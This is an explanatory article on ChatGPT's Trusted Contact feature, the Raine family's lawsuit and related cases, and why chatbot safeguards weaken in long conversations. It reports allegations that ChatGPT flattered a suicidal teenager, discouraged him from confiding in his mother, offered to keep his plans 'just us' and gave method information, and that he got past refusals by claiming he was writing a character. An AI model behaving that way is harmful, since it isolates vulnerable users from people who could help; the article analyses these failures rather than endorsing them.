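# ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature and the lawsuits that came before it

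## What is Trusted Contact, and what led up to it?

Trusted Contact is an optional ChatGPT feature that lets an adult user name another adult whom OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot, may alert if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. The best-known lawsuit over ChatGPT and suicide concerns Adam Raine, who at 16 would have been too young to use the feature.

OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026, after more than eight months of lawsuits. The feature is opt-in, and trained staff review each case before any alert goes out. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's launch post, describes it as building on the alerts that parents could already receive about a teenager's account. Adam Raine, the teenager in the most prominent lawsuit, died five months before those alerts existed. Oddly, given that history, Trusted Contact excludes children and sends no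 alert about adults who have not set it up.

### The sequence of events

- May 2024: OpenAI released GPT-4o, as 404 Media reported. Most of the early lawsuits concern this model.
- 11 April 2025: Adam Raine died by suicide. He had started using ChatGPT the previous September, mainly for schoolwork, according to his parents in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025).
- 26 August 2025: Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death; OpenAI denies responsibility. On the same day, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) noted, the company published a post about its safeguards, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), in which it admitted that they can become less reliable in long conversations.
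- September 2025: OpenAI introduced parental controls, settings that link a parent's account to a teenager's and can alert the parent to signs of acute distress. It had promised them on 2 September, in OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025).
- 6 November 2025: The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, sued in Los Angeles, according to a law firm's alert, McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Theirs was one of seven newer cases that lawyers soon asked the courts to group with the Raines'.
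- 3 February 2026: A San Francisco judge, Stephen M. Murphy, granted that request and brought twelve cases together. His order is the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).
- 27 February 2026: OpenAI announced that a trusted contact feature for adults was coming "soon", in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).
- 7 May 2026: OpenAI launched Trusted Contact.

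The idea of a contact predates most of the lawsuits. In its August 2025 post, published the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said it was considering an opt-in feature that would let ChatGPT reach out to a designated person in severe cases. It was also exploring a way for teenagers, with parental oversight, to name an emergency contact. The deaths themselves may still have influenced the company. OpenAI wrote in the same post that it had planned to publish later, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises had led it to publish sooner.

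OpenAI drew no connection between the coming feature and the court proceedings in its February 2026 post, though covering both there could also suggest that the lawsuits led to the feature. It put the litigation under its own heading and opened that part with the word "Separately".

The proceeding Judge Murphy created is numbered JCCP 5431 and titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". Coordination puts similar lawsuits from different California counties under one judge, who can settle shared questions once for all of them. It does not merge the plaintiffs' claims or decide who is right. OpenAI supported the request for coordination, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the cases, opposed it. The judge also stayed the cases, putting most steps on hold until a coordination trial judge could take over.

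Some of the twelve cases do not concern a death. Of the seven groups of plaintiffs who asked for coordination, four were relatives of someone who had died. The other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, were ChatGPT users suing over harm to themselves.

### The legal terms

The Raines make seven claims, and other plaintiffs make many of the same ones, so the Raines' complaint is a convenient introduction to the legal terms.

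Matthew and Maria Raine bring a wrongful-death claim as parents and a survival action as successors to their son, Adam. In a wrongful-death claim, close relatives sue for their own loss on the ground that someone's wrongful act caused the death. The survival action lets the Raines pursue a claim that Adam could have brought himself for harm he suffered before he died.

Strict product liability makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless. If a ladder snaps, the injured person has to prove that the ladder was defective and that the defect caused the fall, but doesn't have to show who at the factory made a mistake. A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan, so every copy has it. In a failure-to-warn claim, the manufacturer may be liable for not telling users about a danger it knew or could have known about, even if the product works as intended.

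The Raines allege both. Their design claim is that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal.

A company is negligent if it did not take the care that a reasonable company would have taken in its place, and that lapse caused the harm. The Raines make their design and warning arguments again under negligence, which is a sensible precaution. Strict liability doesn't require them to prove carelessness, but it applies to products, and lawyers can dispute whether a chatbot is one. A negligence claim does not depend on whether a chatbot is a product. Lawyers for the plaintiffs who sought coordination told the Superior Court of California that the field has "a paucity of appellate authority", meaning that higher courts have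 hardly ruled on it. Under either theory, a family must still show that ChatGPT contributed to the harm.

The remaining claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

Besides money, the Raines want an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide* gives the example of mandatory age verification for every ChatGPT user. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, the parents ask for safeguards for "minors and other vulnerable users", and the second group can include adults. A feature for adults is therefore closer to the lawsuit's aims than Adam's age suggests, though they don't specifically request a trusted contact there.

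### How ChatGPT's safeguards are layered

"Safeguards" loosely refers to the training, filters and procedures that OpenAI uses to keep ChatGPT from giving harmful answers and to steer people towards help. OpenAI described the main ones in August 2025.

Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to shift to supportive language when someone talks about hurting themselves. The company also trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help. ChatGPT refers people in the United States to 988, the national crisis line, people in Britain to Samaritans, and people elsewhere to an international directory of helplines.

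In addition to the model's safety training, ChatGPT uses classifiers, which are automated systems that score messages for a kind of content, such as self-harm. When a classifier identifies a reply that goes against that training, the system blocks it. The protections are stronger for minors and for people who have not logged in. ChatGPT also suggests taking a break during very long sessions.

These layers are less independent than the image of a stack implies. OpenAI described the logic behind the crisis-line message as "built into model behavior", so anything that weakens the model's training may also weaken the referral. A classifier can in principle catch what the model lets through, but OpenAI conceded that some content had got past the block, usually because the classifier had underestimated how severe it was.

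OpenAI also uses human review, in which trained staff read conversations that an automated system has flagged. In August 2025 OpenAI described this only for users who were planning to harm other people. Reviewers could ban an account, and the company might refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. OpenAI did not refer people at risk of harming themselves to the police, citing the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT.

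OpenAI has added more safeguards since then. In September 2025 it announced that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem at some length before answering. In 2026 it described safety summaries, short notes that give the model context about risks that only become clear over time.

All of these measures, apart from human review, operate inside the chat. They change what the user reads, but the user still has to decide whether to call the helpline or close the window. The parental alerts of September 2025 could also bring in someone else. Trusted Contact does the same for adults who sign up. It also uses human reviewers for self-harm, whereas the August 2025 post had described them only for threats to others. The older measures remain in place, and OpenAI said at launch that the feature does not replace professional care or crisis services.

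### How many users discuss suicide

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gives the only official estimate, that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". OpenAI gave no headcount, but it had said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) used that figure to calculate a total of about 1.2 million people.

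This figure counts people whose messages contained certain signs in a given week, not attempts or deaths. Multiplying it by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may be counted in many weeks. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Unlike the first estimate, this one includes implicit indicators, so the two percentages do not measure quite the same thing.

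OpenAI called the estimate an initial analysis that might change materially. Because few users show these signs, even a small rate of false alarms can greatly inflate the count. If the detector wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who had shown no such signs, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms among 800 million people, or two-thirds of the 1.2 million. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, but it did not publish the detector's error rate. The detector will also miss some people, and a count of explicit indicators excludes anyone who only hinted at suicide. The post does not give enough information to tell whether the true number is more likely to be higher or lower.

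Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had caused anyone's distress. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is available at any hour, and OpenAI pointed out that any very large group of users will include people in distress. Testing whether ChatGPT plays a causal role would require following people over time or comparing users with similar people who do not use it, and the estimate involves no such comparison. It also does not show whether some of these conversations helped.

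The figure also does not measure how often ChatGPT answered badly. In the same post, OpenAI reported that its updated model behaved as desired in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide. The other 9% cannot be applied to the 1.2 million, because OpenAI picked test cases that were likely to produce failures, and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

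OpenAI appears not to have published a newer estimate. In September 2026, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used the October 2025 data for its figure of more than a million weekly users who discuss suicide and self-harm. OpenAI released figures on teenagers the following month, but those reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) measure time spent using the chatbot, which averaged under 15 minutes a day, with fewer than 2% of teenagers using it for more than three hours at a stretch. The number of weekly users has grown, to more than 900 million in February 2026 according to OpenAI. If the old share of 0.15% still held, about 1.35 million of them would be having these conversations, but it is unknown whether it does, because both the model and its users have changed. The 0.15% also isn't broken down by age, so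 it doesn't show how many of these people are adults who could turn on Trusted Contact and how many are too young for it, as Adam Raine was.

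## What does the Raine family accuse OpenAI of, and how does OpenAI answer?

Matthew and Maria Raine accuse OpenAI of building a chatbot that became the closest confidant of their son Adam, gave him information about suicide and steered him away from people who might have stopped him. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It says that he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he broke OpenAI's terms of use.

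The parents set out their case in Raine and Raine's *Complaint* (2025) of 26 August and revised it in Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint* of 22 October 2025. The seven claims stayed the same, but the document grew from nearly 40 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’* (2025), to 54. Most of the new material concerns OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT and the company's conduct after the parents sued.

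### From homework to crisis

According to the Raines, Adam's early chats were about geometry, chemistry, Spanish verbs, university admissions and California's rules for teenage drivers. In late autumn 2024 he began to write about loneliness and about feeling nothing after his grandmother and his dog died. ChatGPT allegedly replied with sympathy and open-ended questions but did not suggest a mental health professional. In December he told it that he found the possibility of suicide calming. In the reply his parents quote, ChatGPT assured him that many anxious people take comfort in similar thoughts.

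The Raines allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT gave Adam detailed information about suicide methods, sometimes along with a mention of crisis services. They describe four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April, and say he told ChatGPT about each. ChatGPT suggested medical attention after the last two. They say it never ended a conversation and that nobody in the family received a warning.

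The allegations about Adam's family are the most relevant to Trusted Contact, because the feature brings in another person. Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, using transcripts the family supplied, that on a Saturday in March Adam told ChatGPT it was his only friend, except perhaps his brother. ChatGPT answered that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", while it had "seen it all". The Raines allege that on 24 March Adam told ChatGPT he had tried to let his mother notice an injury and she had said nothing, and that ChatGPT replied, "You're not invisible to me."

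Three days later he described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health. The Raines quote ChatGPT as replying that it was "okay—and honestly wise—to avoid opening up to your mom". Minutes later Adam wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room "so someone finds it and tries to stop me". ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to and added: "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." It also offered to help him think through who "might be safest" to tell, or to "keep it just here, just us".

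If the chats are quoted accurately, Adam wanted somebody to notice. His mother lived in the same house, but ChatGPT had no feature at the time that could have alerted her without his involvement. Bradley Stein, a child psychiatrist quoted in Oman Observer, called chatbots "really stupid" at recognising when to "pass this along to someone with more expertise", though he also thought they could be an incredible resource for children working through problems.

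The parents also allege that in Adam's last days, ChatGPT told him he did not owe them his survival, offered to help him write them a note, and answered practical questions about his preparations hours before he died.

### OpenAI's rules on self-harm

To show that these replies came from the product's design, the Raines trace three versions of OpenAI's instructions to its models.

In July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for inappropriate content, including self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that". The Raines read this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the wording they quote covers only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". A teenager who writes that life feels meaningless is not obviously asking for such content. OpenAI has also said that from early 2023 it trained its models to respond supportively to people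 who talk about hurting themselves, which is hard to reconcile with a flat refusal that lasted until May 2024. The guidelines are better evidence that ChatGPT should have refused to discuss methods of self-harm than that it should have refused to discuss despair.

OpenAI replaced those guidelines on 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, with the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Under its mental health rules, the assistant should give users "a space" to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, and it "should not change or quit the conversation". The Raines rely heavily on those last words, arguing that OpenAI had ordered ChatGPT both to keep talking about self-harm and to avoid encouraging it, and that ChatGPT could not reconcile the two. They had already objected in August to a different instruction, "assume best intentions",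 which they say stopped ChatGPT from asking users what they meant.

In the third version, dated 12 February 2025, OpenAI moved suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section headed "Take extra care in risky situations", where it required the assistant to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm". The Raines point out that copyrighted material stayed on the list of content the assistant had to refuse. OpenAI also made the instruction about staying in the conversation firmer, replacing "should not" with "never".

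But the February text also said that ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and told it to avoid normalising harmful behaviour. Several of the alleged replies seem to plainly break those rules, which would suggest that OpenAI trained ChatGPT badly. The Raines argue instead that ChatGPT was following bad rules that OpenAI chose to write. They say the replies follow a pattern that the Model Spec set out, in which ChatGPT acknowledges the feeling, reassures the user and keeps the conversation going. They also say the instruction never to leave the conversation undercut every other precaution. OpenAI's explanation is that safeguards weaken over long conversations. The Raines call this a distraction, although they also plead the weakness as a separate defect.

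The dates create some difficulty for the parents' case. Adam started using ChatGPT in September 2024, so the 2022 refusal rule never applied to his chats. ChatGPT allegedly began giving him information about suicide methods in January 2025, so the February revision cannot explain it. The Raines also give two dates for when OpenAI dropped the refusal rule: May 2024 in most of the amended complaint, and February 2025 in one passage of the design claim.

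The family does attribute a surge in the boy's use of ChatGPT to the February rule change, with his use rising from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours by March. These figures cover only one boy, whose crisis was deepening over the same months, so they can't show whether he wrote more because the rules had changed or because he was getting worse.

### Memory, flattery and the rush to launch

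The Raines also blame features unrelated to rules about suicide. GPT-4o could store details from one chat and use them in later ones. OpenAI switched this memory on by default, and Adam left it on. The Raines allege that over months the system built up a psychiatric profile of him and used it to hold his attention. They also blame its human-sounding language ("I'm here for you") and its tendency to agree with whatever he said. Together, they say, these features made ChatGPT seem to understand him better than his family did. An OpenAI developer also criticized the model, describing it as "insufficiently aligned" in its dealings with users, according to The Decoder.

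Memory also matters to the case because a system that retained months of suicidal messages could have used them to recognize that a new question was dangerous. The Raines say OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to disregard that history and assume innocent intent each time. If a jury accepts this, then memory helped Adam feel understood but did not make him safer.

California law has two tests for a design defect, and the Raines invoke both. A jury can consider what an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, it helps a plaintiff to name a safer design that the maker could have used. As their example, the Raines point to the refusals that ChatGPT already gave over copyright. It declined a request for the full text of *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI, and also refused when Adam asked for a picture of a famous person.

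Those examples show that OpenAI could make ChatGPT refuse, but not that ending the conversation is safer for someone in crisis. That person may then be alone with the same thoughts, while a user who can't get a free book loses very little. The argument is much stronger for questions about suicide methods, because ChatGPT can refuse to answer them and still continue the conversation.

The last part of the Raines' argument about design is that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing. They say Altman learned that Google would present a new model on 14 May 2024 and brought GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May. They cite reports that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week, and allege that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time to test the model for dangerous behaviour. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch, and Jan Leike, who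 co-led a safety team, left a few days later.

A short test period would support the negligence claims if a longer one would probably have exposed the behaviour that Adam met, but it is not itself a defect in the product. The Raines try to make that link by alleging that OpenAI designed GPT-4o for long conversations but tested its safety almost entirely with single questions. Sutskever's and Leike's departures are weaker evidence. Leike complained in public that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but his team worked on catastrophic risks from AI, which are very different from the risks of a teenager's late-night chats.

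### What OpenAI's systems allegedly recorded

The Raines say OpenAI's own classifiers tracked Adam's decline by giving every message and image a probability score. Both complaints contain the same figures:

| Alleged measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged messages scoring over 50% | 181 |
| Flagged messages scoring over 90% | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week | 2–3 in December 2024, over 20 by April 2025 |
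| Mentions of suicide | 213 by Adam, 1,275 by ChatGPT |
| Average daily use by March 2025 | 3.7 hours |
| Conversations with mental health themes | 67% |
| Self-harm score of the last image Adam sent | 0% |

The weekly trend is the most telling of these, since the rise from two or three flags to more than 20 is visible at any threshold. The gap between 213 and 1,275 mentions may be less bad than it sounds, because ChatGPT writes longer messages than its users do, and a reply that names a suicide prevention line presumably counts as a mention. More than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or lower, so OpenAI could say that many were doubtful, but it could hardly say that of the 23 with the highest scores.

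The 0% score is strange given the Raines' account. They say the last image showed Adam's preparations, and they quote ChatGPT as replying, a little later in the same exchange, that it knew what he was asking. The score could easily have come from a separate tool that rated the image without the months of messages before it.

It is also unclear where the scores came from. The Raines write that OpenAI's systems flagged the messages in real time, but they attribute the 0% to the company's Moderation API, which OpenAI offers to outside developers. Their lawyers had Adam's account data and could have run his messages through that tool after his death. If so, the scores would show what OpenAI could have detected, and the family would still need the company's internal records to prove what it did detect while he was alive. This matters for the failure-to-warn and negligence claims, which depend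 partly on what OpenAI knew or should have known.

The complaint also contains differing message counts. The Raines say that Adam's use rose to more than 300 "chats" a day by April, that he sent over 300 messages in a single day, and that he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. The last two figures are consistent if ChatGPT answered each message once, since 325 messages from Adam would make 650 in total. It is unclear whether 300 was typical or a single peak. The parents also date the exchange about the note to five days before Adam's death in their summary, but to 10 April, the day before he died, in their detailed account.

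### From haste to intent

In August, Matthew and Maria Raine mainly blamed the faulty rules on time pressure, alleging that the early launch had "forced" OpenAI to write instructions that contradicted one another. By October, they were alleging that OpenAI had twice deliberately removed a working safeguard because refusals cut conversations short and the company wanted people to keep talking.

The Raines' first complaint had already alleged "conscious disregard" for the safety of minors and called the death a predictable result of deliberate design choices. The amendment hardly changed this accusation about state of mind, but gave it a more specific basis. That could affect damages, because California allows punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the plaintiff, only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Conscious disregard of safety can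 amount to malice. Proof that a company knowingly removed a protection to raise usage would make a much stronger case for punitive damages than proof that it wrote muddled rules in a hurry, which may show only negligence.

The amended complaint keeps the older explanation alongside the new one, and both can be true, since a company can want more engagement and also be in a hurry. But the Raines have so far offered mostly inference about the motive. The Model Spec passages they quote mention users' autonomy and helping people feel heard, but not keeping them online. The Raines also claim that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises after May 2024, but they make this claim "on information and belief", which means they believe it but cannot yet document it. Internal messages or staff testimony could settle the question of motive either way.

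### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It argued that a full reading of the chat history shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. His parents' complaint supports this, quoting a message in which he wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that, according to OpenAI, he was also taking a medication that could make such thoughts worse. ChatGPT could still have contributed to his death. A bad reply may do the most harm to someone already at risk, and his parents argue that OpenAI should have designed for users like him.

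**Referrals to help.** OpenAI says ChatGPT pointed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". The Washington Post counted 74 warnings against suicide and 243 mentions of one method in data that the family's lawyers shared, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. The totals may differ because OpenAI would count advice to talk to a friend, which might not be a warning against suicide. The Raines do not dispute that there were dozens. They allege that ChatGPT gently suggested reaching out and then carried on. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's online safety group, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while continuing the conversation "doesn't interrupt harmful engagement". A large number of referrals can help the plaintiffs, because it means the system repeatedly detected the danger.

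OpenAI also says that in his last weeks Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, and that they had ignored him. The exchange about his mother and the injury fits this account. It also fits his parents' account, because ChatGPT allegedly treated her silence as proof that she could not see his pain, instead of urging him to tell her outright.

OpenAI says Adam got around the safeguards by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was building a character. The Raines quote that exchange too. ChatGPT did not answer at first and gave crisis resources, then answered once he said it was for a character. But the Raines also quote an earlier reply in which ChatGPT offered to help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle". As the Raines read it, that reply gave him the excuse. They can also point to his messages about his attempts, in which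 he used no pretext. OpenAI's argument applies best to his first requests for information and does little to explain what ChatGPT said after he had been frank.

**Terms of use.** OpenAI says that Adam, as a minor, should not have used ChatGPT without a parent's consent and should not have bypassed its protective measures (Euronews, 2025). Its policies also prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm (PC Gamer, citing images of the filing). OpenAI therefore argues that his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm (quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

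"Unforeseeable" is the weak word in that list, because OpenAI wrote rules for conversations about self-harm in 2022, 2024 and 2025 and plainly expected people to have them. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age as 16. OpenAI cites another clause, in which users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. That would be a natural defence if the chatbot had given Adam false information, but his parents complain that it encouraged him and gave him information he could use.

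OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that he had obtained detailed information about suicide elsewhere, including from at least one other AI platform and one website. If so, it is harder to argue that he learned what he knew only from ChatGPT. This does not answer the allegations about his family, such as the claim that ChatGPT advised him against confiding in his mother, because a website with information would not have done that.

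OpenAI also raised broader legal defences. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* lists comparative fault, which reduces damages by the share of blame that falls on others, and Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. For Section 230 to apply, a court would have to treat text that ChatGPT composed as someone else's content.

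Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". He also said the company had ignored the two Model Spec changes and had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

### The sealed transcripts

Each side accuses the other of leaving things out, and outsiders have had little way to check. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), posted on the day it answered the lawsuit, OpenAI said the original complaint had used "selective portions of his chats that require more context". It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them, and said it had done so to limit how much sensitive material was made public. On 17 December it added that the family had chosen to keep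 only part of the transcripts sealed and that it would follow the court's decision. Ten days later the full conversations were still not public, according to a Washington Post article quoted by Currier (2025).

The complaint does quote selectively. Tuquero found that ChatGPT's reply about Adam's brother ran to 384 words, of which the complaint quotes 39. The rest might soften the message or make it worse, and could change how a jury sees it. It is harder to imagine context that would excuse the advice not to let anyone find the sign, unless ChatGPT went on to urge Adam to tell someone straight away. But the parents quote it as offering to keep the matter between the two of them.

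### What a jury would have to decide

OpenAI answered the suit with a general denial, which in California disputes all of a plaintiff's allegations. In practice, both sides accept that Adam used ChatGPT heavily, discussed suicide with it at length, and had suicidal thoughts before he started using it. They also accept that ChatGPT often referred him to help and that he sometimes got past its warnings. OpenAI has called the quoted chats selective but has not publicly called them invented. The wording of the Model Spec is also on record. The sides disagree about what the rules meant, why OpenAI changed them, what it knew about Adam, and whether any of this led to his death.

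Under California law, causation depends on whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The conduct must be more than a remote or trivial factor, but it need not be the only cause, so Adam's earlier illness would not by itself defeat the claim. OpenAI would win on causation if jurors concluded that he would have died in the same way without the conduct his parents complain of.

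Jurors would have to imagine how the months before April 2025 would have gone if ChatGPT had behaved differently, and their conclusion may depend on which behavior they change. If ChatGPT had refused to discuss methods, Adam might have found the information somewhere else, as OpenAI says he did. If it had told him on 27 March to go to his mother, or had not discouraged his plan to be found, she might have learned of the danger two weeks before he died. The second scenario requires fewer assumptions about what he would have done next, because he had allegedly already said he wanted someone to stop him.

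J. Eli Wade-Scott, another of the family's lawyers, told Tuquero that ChatGPT "was the last thing that Adam talked to before he ended his life". The timing makes it plausible that ChatGPT influenced him but cannot prove it, because a person in that state might turn to a chatbot at the end whatever it had said before. The order of events across the full transcripts would be better evidence, for example whether Adam's plans advanced after particular replies and whether he ever acted on a referral. Psychiatric experts would presumably disagree about how to interpret it. No jury has yet decided the question, and the case is now part of JCCP 5431 with the others.

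## Why do ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations?

There are several plausible reasons, and OpenAI has said little about which matter most. A long conversation can make a model depart from the behaviour it learned in training, an agreeable model can increasingly go along with its user, and people often reveal danger so gradually that no single message looks alarming. A longer conversation also gives a chatbot more chances to fail, even if it doesn't become more likely to fail on each message.

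### What OpenAI admitted

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. OpenAI gave the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent. ChatGPT correctly points the user to a hotline at first, but after many messages over a long period, it "might eventually offer an answer that goes against our safeguards".

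In its admission, OpenAI gave no failure rate, named no model and did not say how many messages make a conversation long. It said it had "learned over time" about the problem, but did not say when. It did not mention Adam Raine or say that his conversations had gone wrong in this way.

OpenAI was already strengthening ChatGPT's safeguards within long conversations, but it was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond properly when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another. Adam's parents describe "thousands of chats" over a few months, so what ChatGPT carried over between chats may matter as much in his case as the length of any one chat.

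### Possible causes

A language model writes each reply by predicting what text should follow the conversation so far. Both its safety training and the conversation itself affect which replies are likely. When someone asks a dangerous question in a first message, there is little earlier text to influence the reply, so the training has a strong effect. Two hundred messages later, the model is also predicting from a long record of the exchange, including its own replies, which makes another answer in the same warm and confiding manner more likely. The safety training still affects the reply, but it now has to outweigh the influence of those earlier messages.

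The problem would be worse if developers trained the model mainly on short exchanges, because the training data would include few examples of refusals late in a long conversation. OpenAI has not published the lengths of the conversations it used for safety training, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one given how the company tested GPT-4o.

ChatGPT's agreeableness probably adds to the drift. In a passage that Raine and Raine quote, OpenAI conceded that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", and that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. One such reply may do little harm, but many of them can leave a user's bleakest beliefs unchallenged. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, a study of nine chatbots and simulated vulnerable users, found that risk typically built up over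 several turns of seemingly supportive replies and seldom appeared as a single catastrophic answer. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* cites research in which empathy and talk of a relationship usually first appeared after the second turn and then escalated.

A chatbot can also miss danger even when its training hasn't weakened. Someone may mention bad sleep in one message, skipped meals in another and avoiding friends in a third, all while asking for help with an essay. A model that mostly responds to the latest request can overlook the pattern after 20 messages as easily as after 300. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress.

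### More chances to fail

Long conversations would produce more failures than short ones even if the safeguards did not weaken. Suppose, for illustration, that each of a chatbot's replies has a 99.9% chance of being safe. The chance that 300 replies are all safe is then 0.999^300, or about 74%, which leaves about a 26% chance of at least one failure.

Suppose the same chatbot also gets worse, so that its replies are safe 99.8% of the time in the second hundred replies and 99.5% in the third. The chance of at least one failure rises to 55%.

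| Replies (invented figures) | Chance of a failure if safety stays at 99.9% | Chance of a failure if safety falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 101–200 | 9.5% | 18% |
| 201–300 | 9.5% | 39% |
| Whole conversation | 26% | 55% |

Opening a new chat should help if safety falls with length, because it removes the earlier messages that were weakening the safeguards. If safety is constant, a new chat doesn't help, and the developer has to make every reply safer or give the user reasons to stop. A single bad answer late in a long conversation is consistent with either explanation.

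The arithmetic assumes that each reply fails independently. Real failures probably cluster, because a bad reply stays in the conversation and may make the next one worse. At the same average failure rate, clustering would concentrate the failures in fewer conversations.

For its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran long conversations with simulated users who tried to draw out bad answers, and measured the share of replies that followed its policies. On self-harm, the share rose from 90.4% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 95.5% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 97.7% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. That is a large improvement, but at 97.7% a chatbot would have about a 50% chance of failing at least once in 30 replies if failures were independent. Most real users do not press as hard as the simulated ones.

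In the same card, OpenAI estimated that 99.9973% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's replies to ordinary traffic would comply with its self-harm policy. That total includes replies to unrelated requests, such as those for recipes or spreadsheet formulas, which makes the rate look much better. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that roughly 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If all the violations were in replies to those messages, about 5% of those replies would violate the policy. The two estimates come from different months and models, and OpenAI's other safeguards would catch some of the bad replies, so the 5% is only a guide to how much the failure rate depends on which messages are counted.

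### OpenAI's test results

The Raines cite two GPT-4o scores on requests for self-harm instructions from the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published on 7 August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100% when testers asked one question at a time, and 73.5% in conversations with several rounds of messages. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published two days earlier, gives the same 73.5%, along with a perfect score on the standard test for self-harm intent and instructions combined. The Raines call these success rates for "identifying" such content, but OpenAI measured how often GPT-4o avoided giving an answer that broke the company's policy, using another model as the grader.

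The 26.5-percentage-point drop can't be attributed to length alone, because OpenAI changed more than length between the two tests. It designed the multi-turn set to be harder, using conversations that were "less straightforward", and warned that scores would be lower. GPT-4o's score fell even further on requests about non-violent crime, from 98.3% to 57.3%. To isolate the effect of length, OpenAI would have had to put the same request at the start of some conversations and near the end of others.

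The low score still reflects badly on GPT-4o. OpenAI's o4-mini, a smaller model trained to reason before answering, scored 90.1% on the same self-harm conversations, so a high score was possible. OpenAI also acknowledged that its recent models scored nearly perfectly on the older test, so it was no longer useful for measuring progress. GPT-4o's perfect score on that test was weak evidence that the model was safe in real conversations.

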